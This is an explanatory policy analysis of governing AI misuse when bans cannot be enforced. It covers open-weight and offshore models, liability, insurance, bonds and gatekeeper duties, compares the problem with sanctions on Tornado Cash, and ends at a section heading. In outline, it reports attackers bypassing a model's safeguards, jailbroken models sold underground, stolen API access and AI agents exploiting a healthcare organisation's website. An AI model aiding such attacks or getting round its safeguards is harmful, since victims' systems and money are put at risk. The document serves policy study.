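# Liability, insurance and bonds as AI governance when bans on misuse cannot be enforced

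## Why can some bans on AI misuse not be enforced, and what could replace them?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or committing fraud. Governments usually respond to harmful behaviour with a conduct rule, a law that forbids or requires an act and punishes breach whether or not harm follows. A speed limit is a conduct rule, because a driver who exceeds it on an empty road still breaks the law. Other examples are a ban on using a language model to write malware and a duty on companies to train their models to refuse such requests. A second group of laws deals with the results of an act instead of regulating the act itself. Liability law makes someone pay for the damage, while compulsory insurance and bonds ensure that money is available to pay claims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on AI governance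 has concentrated on preventing harm and has neglected what happens afterwards, including who compensates the victim.

The neglect matters because some conduct rules on AI are very hard to enforce. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and some developers publish theirs. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas a closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers send it requests. Other services reach the public from a country whose authorities will not or cannot enforce the law of the victim's country (offshore deployment). Up to four parties may be involved in a harm: the developer, who trains the model; the host, who stores it or runs it for others; the deployer, who builds a service on it; and the user, who gives it instructions. A ban on misuse applies to the user, who is often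 the hardest of the four to find.

### What enforcement needs

To enforce a conduct rule, an authority has to detect the breach, identify the offender, and reach that person or firm by arrest, court order or seizure of assets. The penalty also has to deter, and a fine does not deter offenders who cannot pay it or who treat it as an operating cost.

The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. Suppose that a regulator detects half of all breaches, identifies the offender in half of the breaches it detects, and can reach half of the offenders it identifies. A fine of £10,000 then has an expected value of £1,250. If any of the three proportions is zero, so is the expected fine. A legislature can offset a low proportion by raising the fine, but this works only up to the offender's wealth. Beyond that point the offender is what lawyers call judgment-proof, with too few reachable assets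 to pay what a court could award.

Four cases of AI misuse come up again and again, and enforcement breaks down at a different place in each.

| Case | Detecting the breach | Identifying the offender | Reaching the offender | A penalty that bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User running a downloaded model at home | Fails, unless visible harm follows | Usually fails | Works if the user lives in the country | Prison may; damages rarely |
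| Service hosted abroad | Works | Sometimes works | Fails | Fails without local assets |
| Resold or stolen access to a closed model | Partly works | Fails | Fails while the user is unknown | Weak: a closed account is soon replaced |
| Foreign developer with no local assets | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |

A closed model's developer can log each request, screen it and close the account that sent it. Requests to a downloaded model are logged only on the user's own machine, if at all. Anyone who holds released weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a release. For that reason, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the risk of misuse as permanent. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls usage monitoring "often,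 though not always, infeasible" for developers of open models.

Hardware does place one practical limit on the home user. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year (*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings). Someone with an ordinary gaming computer may therefore be working with abilities that are up to a year old. Anyone who wants newer ones will generally need bigger machines, and if they rent those machines, authorities may be able to reach the company that supplies them.

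A service hosted abroad is easier to find because it needs customers. Underground marketplaces now sell custom models, AI-powered hacking services and "jailbroken" models, whose refusals someone has already bypassed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Investigators can find and buy these services much as criminals can. But if the operator is in a country that declines to act, investigators can't use even good evidence to enforce a ban against the operator.

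When access is resold or stolen, the developer of a closed model can see a harmful request but has trouble identifying who sent it, because the account belongs to a reseller or a theft victim. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 services that resell access to leading models without disclosing how they obtain it, a practice the official terms of service forbid. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17. One had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The researchers also sent test queries to 24 of the resellers' endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) to check whether each provided the advertised model, and 11 failed. An investigator who traces an attack to a reseller therefore cannot rely on the advertised name to establish whose model was used.

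Zhang and colleagues found these services through academic papers, 187 of which had used them, so most of the customers they documented were researchers avoiding high prices or regional blocks. But anyone can use the same channels. Resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price, partly by using stolen credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Closing accounts may not stop the trade. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the investigation behind that story, cites a report by Anthropic that a single proxy network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and that Chinese laboratories were using it to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models.

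The case of the foreign developer differs from the others because nothing is hidden. In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that attackers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities that month. Nothing in this suggests that Zhipu broke a law. But even though everyone knows who released the model and when, if Britain or the United States had required stronger safeguards, they could have enforced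 the requirement only to the extent that the company sells, banks or employs people there.

### How far open models trail closed ones

This matters because open models were only months behind closed ones on cyber skills when AISI tested them in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short, specific tasks as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated break-in to a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model that AISI also named, but its overall abilities level with those of a model from December 2025.

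GLM-5.3 came next. In October 2026, Barry scored it on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests and found that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind closed ones (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the best closed models 171, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Across all abilities, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three.

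The estimated lag depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. The difference is probably because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open models look more capable than they are. The estimates range from about three to ten months, and they show different trends. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow, while Epoch AI's general measure has barely moved.

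For enforcement, the exact length of the delay matters less than the fact that it is measured in months. A rule that keeps a dangerous ability inside a monitored service does so for perhaps half a year, after which something similar is available without the monitoring. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the newest closed models to find and repair weaknesses. But the rule only delays access. Cost does not hold misusers back either once the weights are public. AISI estimates that one long run of the simulated break-in cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which was clearly less capable.

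### What attackers are doing with them

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Officials attributed the speed, persistence and low cost of these attacks to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Johnson in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). (An API is the channel through which software sends requests to a model.) Two of the four hard cases, the downloaded model and the resold account, are therefore already part of ordinary cybercrime.

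CrowdStrike, one of the security companies Johnson spoke to, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly hand decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, with hardly any further instruction. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's website handled database queries. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack. This makes attackers even harder to identify, because investigators have long recognised them by their tools.

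Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives a count for the rise, or says how much of it comes from open models and how much from resold access. Developers' reports cannot supply these figures, because each developer sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and adds that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. AI-driven attacks do seem to be increasing, but nobody has measured how much harm a working ban would have prevented.

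The NCSC's warning also says that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are noisy enough for an alert defender to spot, although Martin notes the agency's caution that future tools may be stealthier. This evidence suggests that victims could have prevented many of the losses more cheaply than anyone else, which weakens the case for making developers pay for all of them. But users can't protect themselves with a security fix that hasn't reached them yet. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the update containing the fix had gone out to users. This was a research demonstration with no real victims.

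### What remains enforceable

Conduct rules on AI are still useful. The four hard cases are hard because of who the offender is, but many of the people and firms around a model are easy to find. Ball observes that a small number of firms build the most advanced systems, which makes their work comparatively visible to the law without a great expansion of the state. He suggests regulating the firm rather than the individual model, since models change almost weekly and companies last longer. A large developer has offices, staff, customers and a bank account, so all four conditions hold for it, at least on paper. They also hold for a rule on whether and how it may release weights, provided the rule applies before the release.

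Authorities can also act through intermediaries, the businesses within their reach that misusers depend on. A cloud provider can check who its customers are and keep records. A model repository, a website such as Hugging Face where people download weights, can take a model down. Removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, but it makes new copies harder to get, which may deter casual misusers. Intermediaries matter most when the developer is abroad, because a government that cannot enforce rules against the developer may still have authority over a cloud provider that runs the model.

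Rules on large domestic developers are therefore the easiest to enforce, rules on private use at home are the hardest, and rules on clouds and repositories fall somewhere in between. Even a rule that is hard to enforce can catch careless violators. But governments do not always focus their efforts where enforcement is weakest. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it has so far left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The review therefore applies to models whose developers can already monitor for misuse.

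Tighter rules on release and hosting also have drawbacks. According to AISI, open weights let legitimate users keep their data in-house, adapt a model to a particular job, rely on a version that no supplier will withdraw, and do safety research that needs access to the weights. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their added risk, but he allowed that this could change. Models released since then are considerably better at attacking computers, so the benefits and risks need to be weighed again.

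### Paying for harm instead

For the remaining cases, where a ban exists but hardly anyone obeys it out of fear, a government could use incentives. Ball points out that governing often works this way, by making behaviour more or less attractive without banning it. The main tools are old, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a company rents out access to an open-weight model, and one of its customers uses the model to break into a hospital's computers and then vanishes. The hospital loses £2 million.

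Under **negligence**, the hospital can recover from the company only if the company caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring repeated warnings about that customer. The hospital has to sue and prove its case, a court decides, and the company pays after judgment, possibly years later. If the company was careful, the hospital bears the loss.

Under **strict liability**, the company pays however careful it was, provided the hospital can show that the company's service caused the harm in the sense the law requires. Economists see an advantage in this, since a company that expects to pay for every loss has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to demand. The obvious objection is that it is unfair to make the company pay for a crime somebody else committed. With or without strict liability, the hospital can recover only what the company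 owns, so if the company has just £50,000, the hospital gets at most £50,000, whatever the court awards.

Liability insurance addresses the risk that a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. The company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the hospital's valid claims up to the policy limit. Governments can leave insurance voluntary or impose an insurance mandate, a law that makes cover a condition of operating. A regulator enforces the mandate by refusing or withdrawing permission to operate. Tran sees insurance as a way to compensate victims without first settling which developer or deployer was at fault, and notes that large insurers have begun to test policies for losses from chatbot errors. Deliberate misuse is a different kind of risk, and a policy that covers honest errors does not necessarily cover it. Insurance also brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when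 someone else will pay. The standard remedy is a risk-rated premium, which falls when the customer takes precautions, but it works only if the insurer can tell which precautions reduce the risk.

A bond resembles insurance, but the company is supposed to bear the loss itself. With a surety bond, the company pays a fee to a guarantor, usually a bank or an insurer, which promises to compensate the hospital, up to the amount of the bond, if the company cannot or will not. The guarantor then recovers the money from the company, so it has good reason to check the company's finances before signing. A cash bond is simpler. The company deposits its own money with a public authority or a trustee at the start, loses some or all of it if the harm occurs, and otherwise gets it back. Nobody has to pursue the company for payment, but the deposit sits idle in the meantime, and a small company may not be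 able to spare it. No bond pays more than its face value, and some conceivable harms, called uninsurable risks, are so large that no firm or insurer could pay for them.

The law can also place duties on intermediaries, for example by requiring cloud providers to verify their customers, keep records and cut off those who attack others. Providers bear the cost from the first day and presumably pass much of it on to their customers. If a regulator fines providers for skipping the checks, the duty is an ordinary conduct rule applied to a target that is easier to reach. If victims can sue providers for the resulting damage, it is a form of liability. Ball proposes using protection from liability as an incentive. Developers who submit to certification by private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Only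 developers who expect to be sued would have a reason to accept, so this scheme also depends on some existing liability.

All of these tools are also law, and somebody has to enforce them. A claim for damages eases one of the four conditions, detection, because a victim generally notices the harm and has reason to complain. The hospital still has to meet the other three by finding a defendant, bringing them before a court and collecting. Suing the vanished customer achieves no more than prosecuting would, and suing a foreign developer without local assets may yield a judgment that nobody pays. Tran stresses that liability regimes still largely stop at national borders. In one of his examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and the chatbot gives false advice. The local company's responsibility is relatively clear, but the American developer's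 remains unsettled.

If a company has posted money in advance, a government can collect it even when it cannot reach the company, but this only works for companies that post the money. An anonymous reseller or an offshore host can ignore a law requiring insurance or a bond as easily as it can ignore the ban on misuse. The requirement can be enforced against firms that want something from the country imposing it, such as customers, data centres or permission to trade. These firms seldom commit the misuse themselves, so the value of charging them depends on how much they can do to stop the people who do.

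## When does liability deter harm that a ban cannot?

Making a company pay for harm changes its behavior only if preventing the harm costs less than paying for it. Economists usually analyze this choice using Becker's account in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), in which people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. The expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, deters them. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will therefore treat a 10% chance of a $1 million fine the same as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine.

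Catching more offenders requires the state to pay for police, courts and lawyers, whereas a larger fine costs almost nothing because it only moves money from the offender to the public. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and fine those few ruinously. Becker points out that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. But some offenders prefer risk, and raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its size by the same percentage. Becker took early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States to suggest that offenders there were mostly of this kind.

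Liability also creates an expected penalty, but a company pays only if harm occurs, and the amount it pays is the harm itself. Suppose a company rents out access to an open-weight model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a customer will use it to do $100 million of damage, perhaps by shutting down a chain of hospitals. Checking customers' identities and screening their requests would cost the company $0.5 million a year and cut the chance to 1%, preventing $1 million of expected harm a year. If the company is strictly liable, is certain to be sued and can pay the damages, the checks also reduce the damages it expects to pay from $2 million a year to $1 million. It therefore has a financial reason to adopt them, and no official has to know what they cost or how well they work.

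### Four grounds for choosing

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the standard comparison of the two approaches, bases the choice between them on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that caused the harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because a regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose two companies each have a 2% chance of an accident, and safety checks costing $0.5 million per company would halve that chance. The first company's customers could do $100 million of damage in an accident, and the second's only $20 million. The checks would therefore prevent $1 million of expected harm at the first company and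 $0.2 million at the second. A regulator who knows only that the average damage is $60 million would judge the checks worthwhile and require them of both companies. This would produce a net gain of $0.5 million at the first company and a net loss of $0.3 million at the second. If each company were instead liable for the full damage, only the first would install the checks, and the total net gain would be $0.5 million rather than $0.2 million.

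The case for regulation is stronger when a company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued. If each of these two companies owned only $20 million, neither would install the checks under liability alone, and the regulator's clumsy standard would be better than nothing. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) proves that regulation does better when companies' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, or when companies differ little in the harm they could do. Otherwise, liability does better.

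Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after something goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes this argument even for negligence, where a court must examine the defendant's conduct. With a hundred companies like the one in the example, courts would hear about two cases a year, while an inspector would have to make a hundred visits to check every company. A trial costs far more than a visit, so the advantage shrinks as accidents become more common.

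Shavell thought that existing law broadly fitted these criteria. Liability mainly covered ordinary accidents, and regulation mainly covered serious hazards to health and the environment. AI misuse looks more like those hazards, because the damage can exceed what the company owns and victims may struggle to trace it to its source.

### When the company cannot pay or escapes suit

Shavell's formal model allows for both problems in one expression. The company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

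x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. Here are the results for the checks on customers:

| Company's position | Expected cost without checks | Expected cost with checks | Reduction in expected damages | Does it pay for the checks? |
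|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, certain suit | $2m | $1.5m | $1m | Yes |
| $20m of assets, certain suit | $0.4m | $0.7m | $0.2m | No |
| Ample assets, 20% chance of suit | $0.4m | $0.7m | $0.2m | No |
| $20m of assets, 20% chance of suit | $0.08m | $0.54m | $0.04m | No |

The checks pay for themselves only if the chance of being sued multiplied by the money available to pay damages is at least $50 million. A company with $60 million and an 80% chance of being sued falls just short, at $48 million, though neither figure looks alarming on its own.

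Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that companies with few assets are also too willing to enter a dangerous business. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than its $100 million. The hosting company in the example has the same incentive. Suppose it earns $1 million a year before any damages. Its customers cause $2 million of expected harm, or $1 million if it spends $0.5 million on checks, so either way society would be better off without it. But with $20 million of assets, it expects to pay only $0.4 million a year in damages, so it stays open.

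A negligence rule can work better than strict liability for a company like this. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care pays no damages, so taking care saves it more. Suppose a court would treat the checks as proper care. A company with $30 million then expects to pay $0.6 million a year in damages if it skips the checks and nothing if it has them, so it spends the $0.5 million. Under strict liability, the checks would save the same company only $0.3 million in damages, so it would skip them. A company needs $25 million in assets for the checks to be worthwhile under negligence and $50 million under strict liability.

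Under negligence, however, the careful company pays nothing towards the $1 million of expected harm that remains, so the business still looks more profitable than it should. Negligence also lacks strict liability's incentive to look for new precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives this as a main reason for preferring strict liability for advanced AI, where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and the most useful precautions may not have been invented.

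### Repairing the incentive

An injurer who cannot pay damages and one who is never caught have the same effect on the sums above, and writers long treated them as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the two, calling the first "judgment proof" and the second a "disappearing defendant". The distinction matters because most remedies work on only one of them.

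If courts multiply damages by five, a company with ample money and a 20% chance of being sued faces a one-in-five chance of paying $500 million, or $100 million on average. The checks again save it $1 million. A multiplier of two and a half would be just enough to justify these checks, but only the full five gives the company the right incentive for every precaution. This is Becker's trade of a lower chance of punishment for a larger penalty, and wealth limits it just as it limits fines. A company with $20 million loses $20 million whether the court awards $100 million or $500 million, so the multiplier adds nothing. Even a company with $100 million, enough to pay for the actual harm, saves only $0.2 million. It would need at least $250 million before the checks paid for themselves. Weil would also raise damages after near misses, to charge companies for catastrophes they could never pay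 for.

The obvious remedy for the company that is easy to sue but poor is to require it to have more money. With $50 million within a court's reach, as its own capital or as a bond, the saving from the checks rises to $0.5 million, which just covers their cost. But such a requirement also shuts out some businesses that benefit society. Suppose a company has $20 million, and its service is worth $3 million a year more than it costs to run. The checks and the expected harm that remains come to $1.5 million, so society gains from the service, yet a $50 million asset requirement would close it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, recognises this drawback in both asset requirements and compulsory insurance, but insurance excludes fewer companies because a company has to afford only the premium.

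The case for compulsory insurance is that few companies in this position would buy enough voluntarily. Cover for $100 million would protect the company's own $20 million, but four-fifths of the premium would go towards damages that the company could never have paid itself. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that cares only about average outcomes buys no cover if its assets are smaller than the harm, and a cautious one buys cover only if its assets are above a certain level.

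Whether an insurance mandate makes the company more careful depends on whether the insurer can verify the company's checks. If so, it can charge a risk-rated premium. Ignoring overheads and profit, that premium is $2 million without the checks and $1 million with them. The company then spends $0.5 million on checks to save $1 million, as it would if it were rich enough to pay for the harm itself. If the insurer cannot verify the checks, it has to charge a flat premium. It expects no checks, so it charges $2 million, and the company would not lower its premium by spending $0.5 million on them.

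Full insurance at a flat premium can be worse than no insurance. Suppose that a cheaper kind of screening reduced the risk just as much for $0.1 million. An uninsured company with $20 million would buy it, to save $0.2 million in expected damages, but a fully insured company on a flat premium would not. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, can at best restore the $0.2 million incentive the company had without insurance, because the company cannot pay more than $20 million. A flat premium does have the merit of making the company pay for the average harm of its business, which drives out companies whose services are worth less than that harm.

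Insurers can observe some precautions much more easily than others. Shavell notes that an insurer can cheaply verify that a safety device has been installed, but may be unable to judge the training of a nuclear plant's operators. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that an AI host asks customers for identification, but will find it harder to tell how seriously its staff take a suspicious request. Besides premiums, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists monitoring, safety conditions, refusal of cover and research into safer methods as tools insurers can use. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when such efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in the answer, but accepts that insurers sometimes fail to achieve this.

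The table below shows how much the $0.5 million checks reduce the company's expected payments under each repair, for a poor company that victims always sue and a rich one that they rarely sue.

| Repair | $20m of assets, certain suit | Ample assets, 20% chance of suit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Damages multiplied by five | $0.2m | $1m |
| At least $50m within reach | $0.5m or more | $0.2m |
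| Compulsory full insurance, risk-rated premium | $1m | $0.2m |
| Compulsory full insurance, flat premium | Nothing | Nothing |
| Liability moved to a solvent party that victims always sue | $1m | $1m |

Insurance does little about escape, because an insurer that expects only one claim in five to arrive will price the policy accordingly.

### Moving liability to someone else

Only transferring liability deals with both problems. Suppose the hosting company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, and the law makes the provider pay for the damage. If the provider can run the checks itself, or refuse to serve a host that does not run them, it will spend $0.5 million to save $1 million. Shavell's 1986 article supports extending liability to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Without that control, the provider can only raise its prices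 or turn customers away.

In a 1986 article, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when it makes sense to hold "gatekeepers" liable. This was his term for private parties who can stop misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense when practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect misconduct at reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, whatever else the wrongdoers might try.

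Reliable prevention is the hardest requirement to meet for AI, because a customer turned away by one provider may find another. Suppose half of the risk that the checks remove moves to a provider outside the law's reach. The overall chance of harm then falls from 2% to 1.5% instead of 1%, and the checks prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, exactly what they cost. If more than half of the risk moves, the checks cost more than they save. The liable provider would still run them, because its own expected damages fall by $1 million either way. Gatekeeper liability can therefore make every company it covers more careful while preventing little harm.

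Providers may also refuse too many customers. A provider that earns $0.3 million a year from a host will not accept $1 million of expected liability for that host unless the host pays extra. This is reasonable if the host is dangerous, but a provider that cannot tell dangerous hosts from harmless ones must charge them all extra or drop them all, and some harmless hosts will lose their service.

### Using rules and liability together

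Governments can use safety rules and liability together. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argued in 1990 that the two can complement each other, because companies often do not know what a court will count as reasonable care. Suppose the rich company that victims always sue is liable only if it is negligent, and believes that a court would find it negligent only 20% of the time if it skipped the checks, and never if it ran them. Skipping them would cost it $0.4 million in expected damages, less than the $0.5 million for the checks, so it would skip them. A rule that requires the checks removes the doubt, particularly where courts treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself. Uncertainty can also lead companies to take excessive precautions, when a little more care seems likely to persuade a court that they were not negligent.

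Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson concluded that a rule used alongside liability should demand less than a rule used alone. Shavell's formal model leads to a similar result through different reasoning. Companies that could do a great deal of harm will do more than a modest rule requires because they fear paying damages, so the regulator need not impose a strict rule on everyone else. But when assets or the chance of suit fall low enough, liability no longer leads any company to do more than the rule requires.

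Courts can also wrongly hold careful companies liable. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of such errors can discourage useful innovation, and that complying with safety standards should sometimes reduce a company's penalties and sometimes protect it from liability. Ball's proposal to shield certified AI developers from lawsuits over misuse follows similar logic. It would give developers more certainty but reduce the pressure on them to look for new precautions.

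Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil, replying to them, gives it a much larger role. They disagree largely about Shavell's question of who knows more. Weil argues that AI developers understand their systems far better than any agency does, and that no agency could write rules that would guarantee safety. This is a good argument about large, solvent domestic developers, but Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve the problem of companies operating from other countries.

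### Why the same obstacles defeat lawsuits

Shavell's formal case for regulating poor or elusive companies assumes that every company must meet the safety standard before it may operate, and that none of them cheats. The hard cases of AI misuse are those where this assumption fails. Liability may not work in those cases either, because the offender's anonymity, distance or poverty usually makes it hard for victims to sue as well.

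Lawsuits help only with detecting breaches. In the earlier example of a regulator that succeeded half the time at each step, one breach in eight led to a penalty. If every victim notices the harm and sues, and the odds of identifying and reaching the offender stay the same, the proportion rises to one in four. The proportion is still zero if nobody can identify the offender.

Liability improves most on a ban when the attacker runs a downloaded model at home, but even then the expected payment can be small. Suppose investigators identify one such attacker in fifty, and half of those they identify have $10,000 to seize while the rest have nothing. The expected payment is $100 per attack. Higher damages would not raise it, because the attackers have no more money to pay. Prison can deter people who cannot pay damages, as Shavell notes, but it is expensive, and the police still have to find them.

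A ban can be easier to enforce than liability when the act is easier to observe than the harm. A fraud that takes $100 from each of a million people does $100 million of damage, yet hardly any of the victims would sue for $100, and some may never notice the loss. The service that sold the fraudsters their tools, however, may have advertised openly. An authority could use those advertisements to enforce a ban on selling such tools, provided that the seller is somewhere the authority can act.

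Liability can also deter less than fines when a company has few assets but a regulator can inspect and fine it, because inspections can be much more frequent than disasters. If a regulator inspects one company in twenty each year, a fine of a little over $10 million for skipping the checks is enough to make a company with $20 million install them. Under liability, the same company could lose everything it owns but still wouldn't install the checks, because they change the chance of that loss by only one percentage point.

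In the remaining cases, the wrongdoer is out of reach but somebody else, such as a host or a cloud provider, is not, and liability can deter harm that a ban on misuse cannot. But if a court can make the provider pay damages, a regulator can usually order it to check its customers, so liability should be compared with a rule for providers rather than with the failed ban on users. Liability is better if providers know more than the regulator about which checks work, and a rule is better if the useful checks are well known and some providers would be unable to pay damages. Neither has much effect on a party with no precautions left to take. For example, a developer that published a model's weights two years ago cannot screen the people who use them now, so the threat of damages could have influenced only what it did before publication.

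## What happened when governments tried to regulate crypto and decentralised finance?

Cryptocurrency gave governments early experience of software that nobody can recall and of companies that serve the public from abroad. A cryptocurrency such as ether exists only as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Ethereum, the blockchain that records ether, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out automatically when someone sends the right instruction. Decentralised finance (DeFi) means lending, trading and other financial services that use smart contracts instead of a bank. If the programmers of a smart contract give up the power to change it, it runs for as long as the blockchain does, and they cannot withdraw it, just as an AI developer cannot withdraw published weights.

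Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts of this kind that acts as a mixer, a service that hides where money came from. Because the ledger is public, anyone who knows that an address (roughly, an account number) belongs to Alice can see every payment she makes from it. To move money without being traced, she deposits a fixed sum, say 1 ether, in a pool with identical deposits from other people, and keeps a secret code. Later she sends the contract a mathematical proof that she holds the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays 1 ether to a new address. If the pool holds a thousand people's deposits, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose money came out. Separate pools take deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether, and each gives good privacy only if many other people use it.

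Some people used Tornado Cash to keep acquaintances from seeing their spending, but thieves used it too. In early 2022 North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million from a blockchain project called Ronin and sent stolen tokens through Tornado Cash, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. This made it illegal for Americans, and anyone in the United States, to deal with it. But its developers had given up control of the contracts in 2020, so the Treasury had nobody it could order to switch them off and could only threaten people who used them or helped others to use them.

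### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted deposits and withdrawals in Tornado Cash's four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three-quarters. The announcement seems to have surprised investors. Tornado Cash's voting token had reached a local peak the day before, and it lost about 60% of its market value over the next few days.

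In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) of the University of Zurich added two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and followed all three until 19 June 2025. They found that use fell by more than 90% on each within a month of the sanctions.

The 72% and 90% estimates seem to differ mostly because they use different starting points. Both studies put weekly activity on Ethereum in the hundreds after the sanctions. But the Zurich study, by Cristodaro and colleagues, compares this with an earlier average of more than 3,800 deposits a week, over three times the New York figure. That average cannot cover the whole period since January 2020, because it would imply about half a million deposits by August 2022, and the study's table lists only about 202,000 up to June 2025. It presumably describes a busier period. The 72% estimate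 is therefore safer for Ethereum, but the Zurich study shows a similar collapse on two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States.

### Whether the money came back

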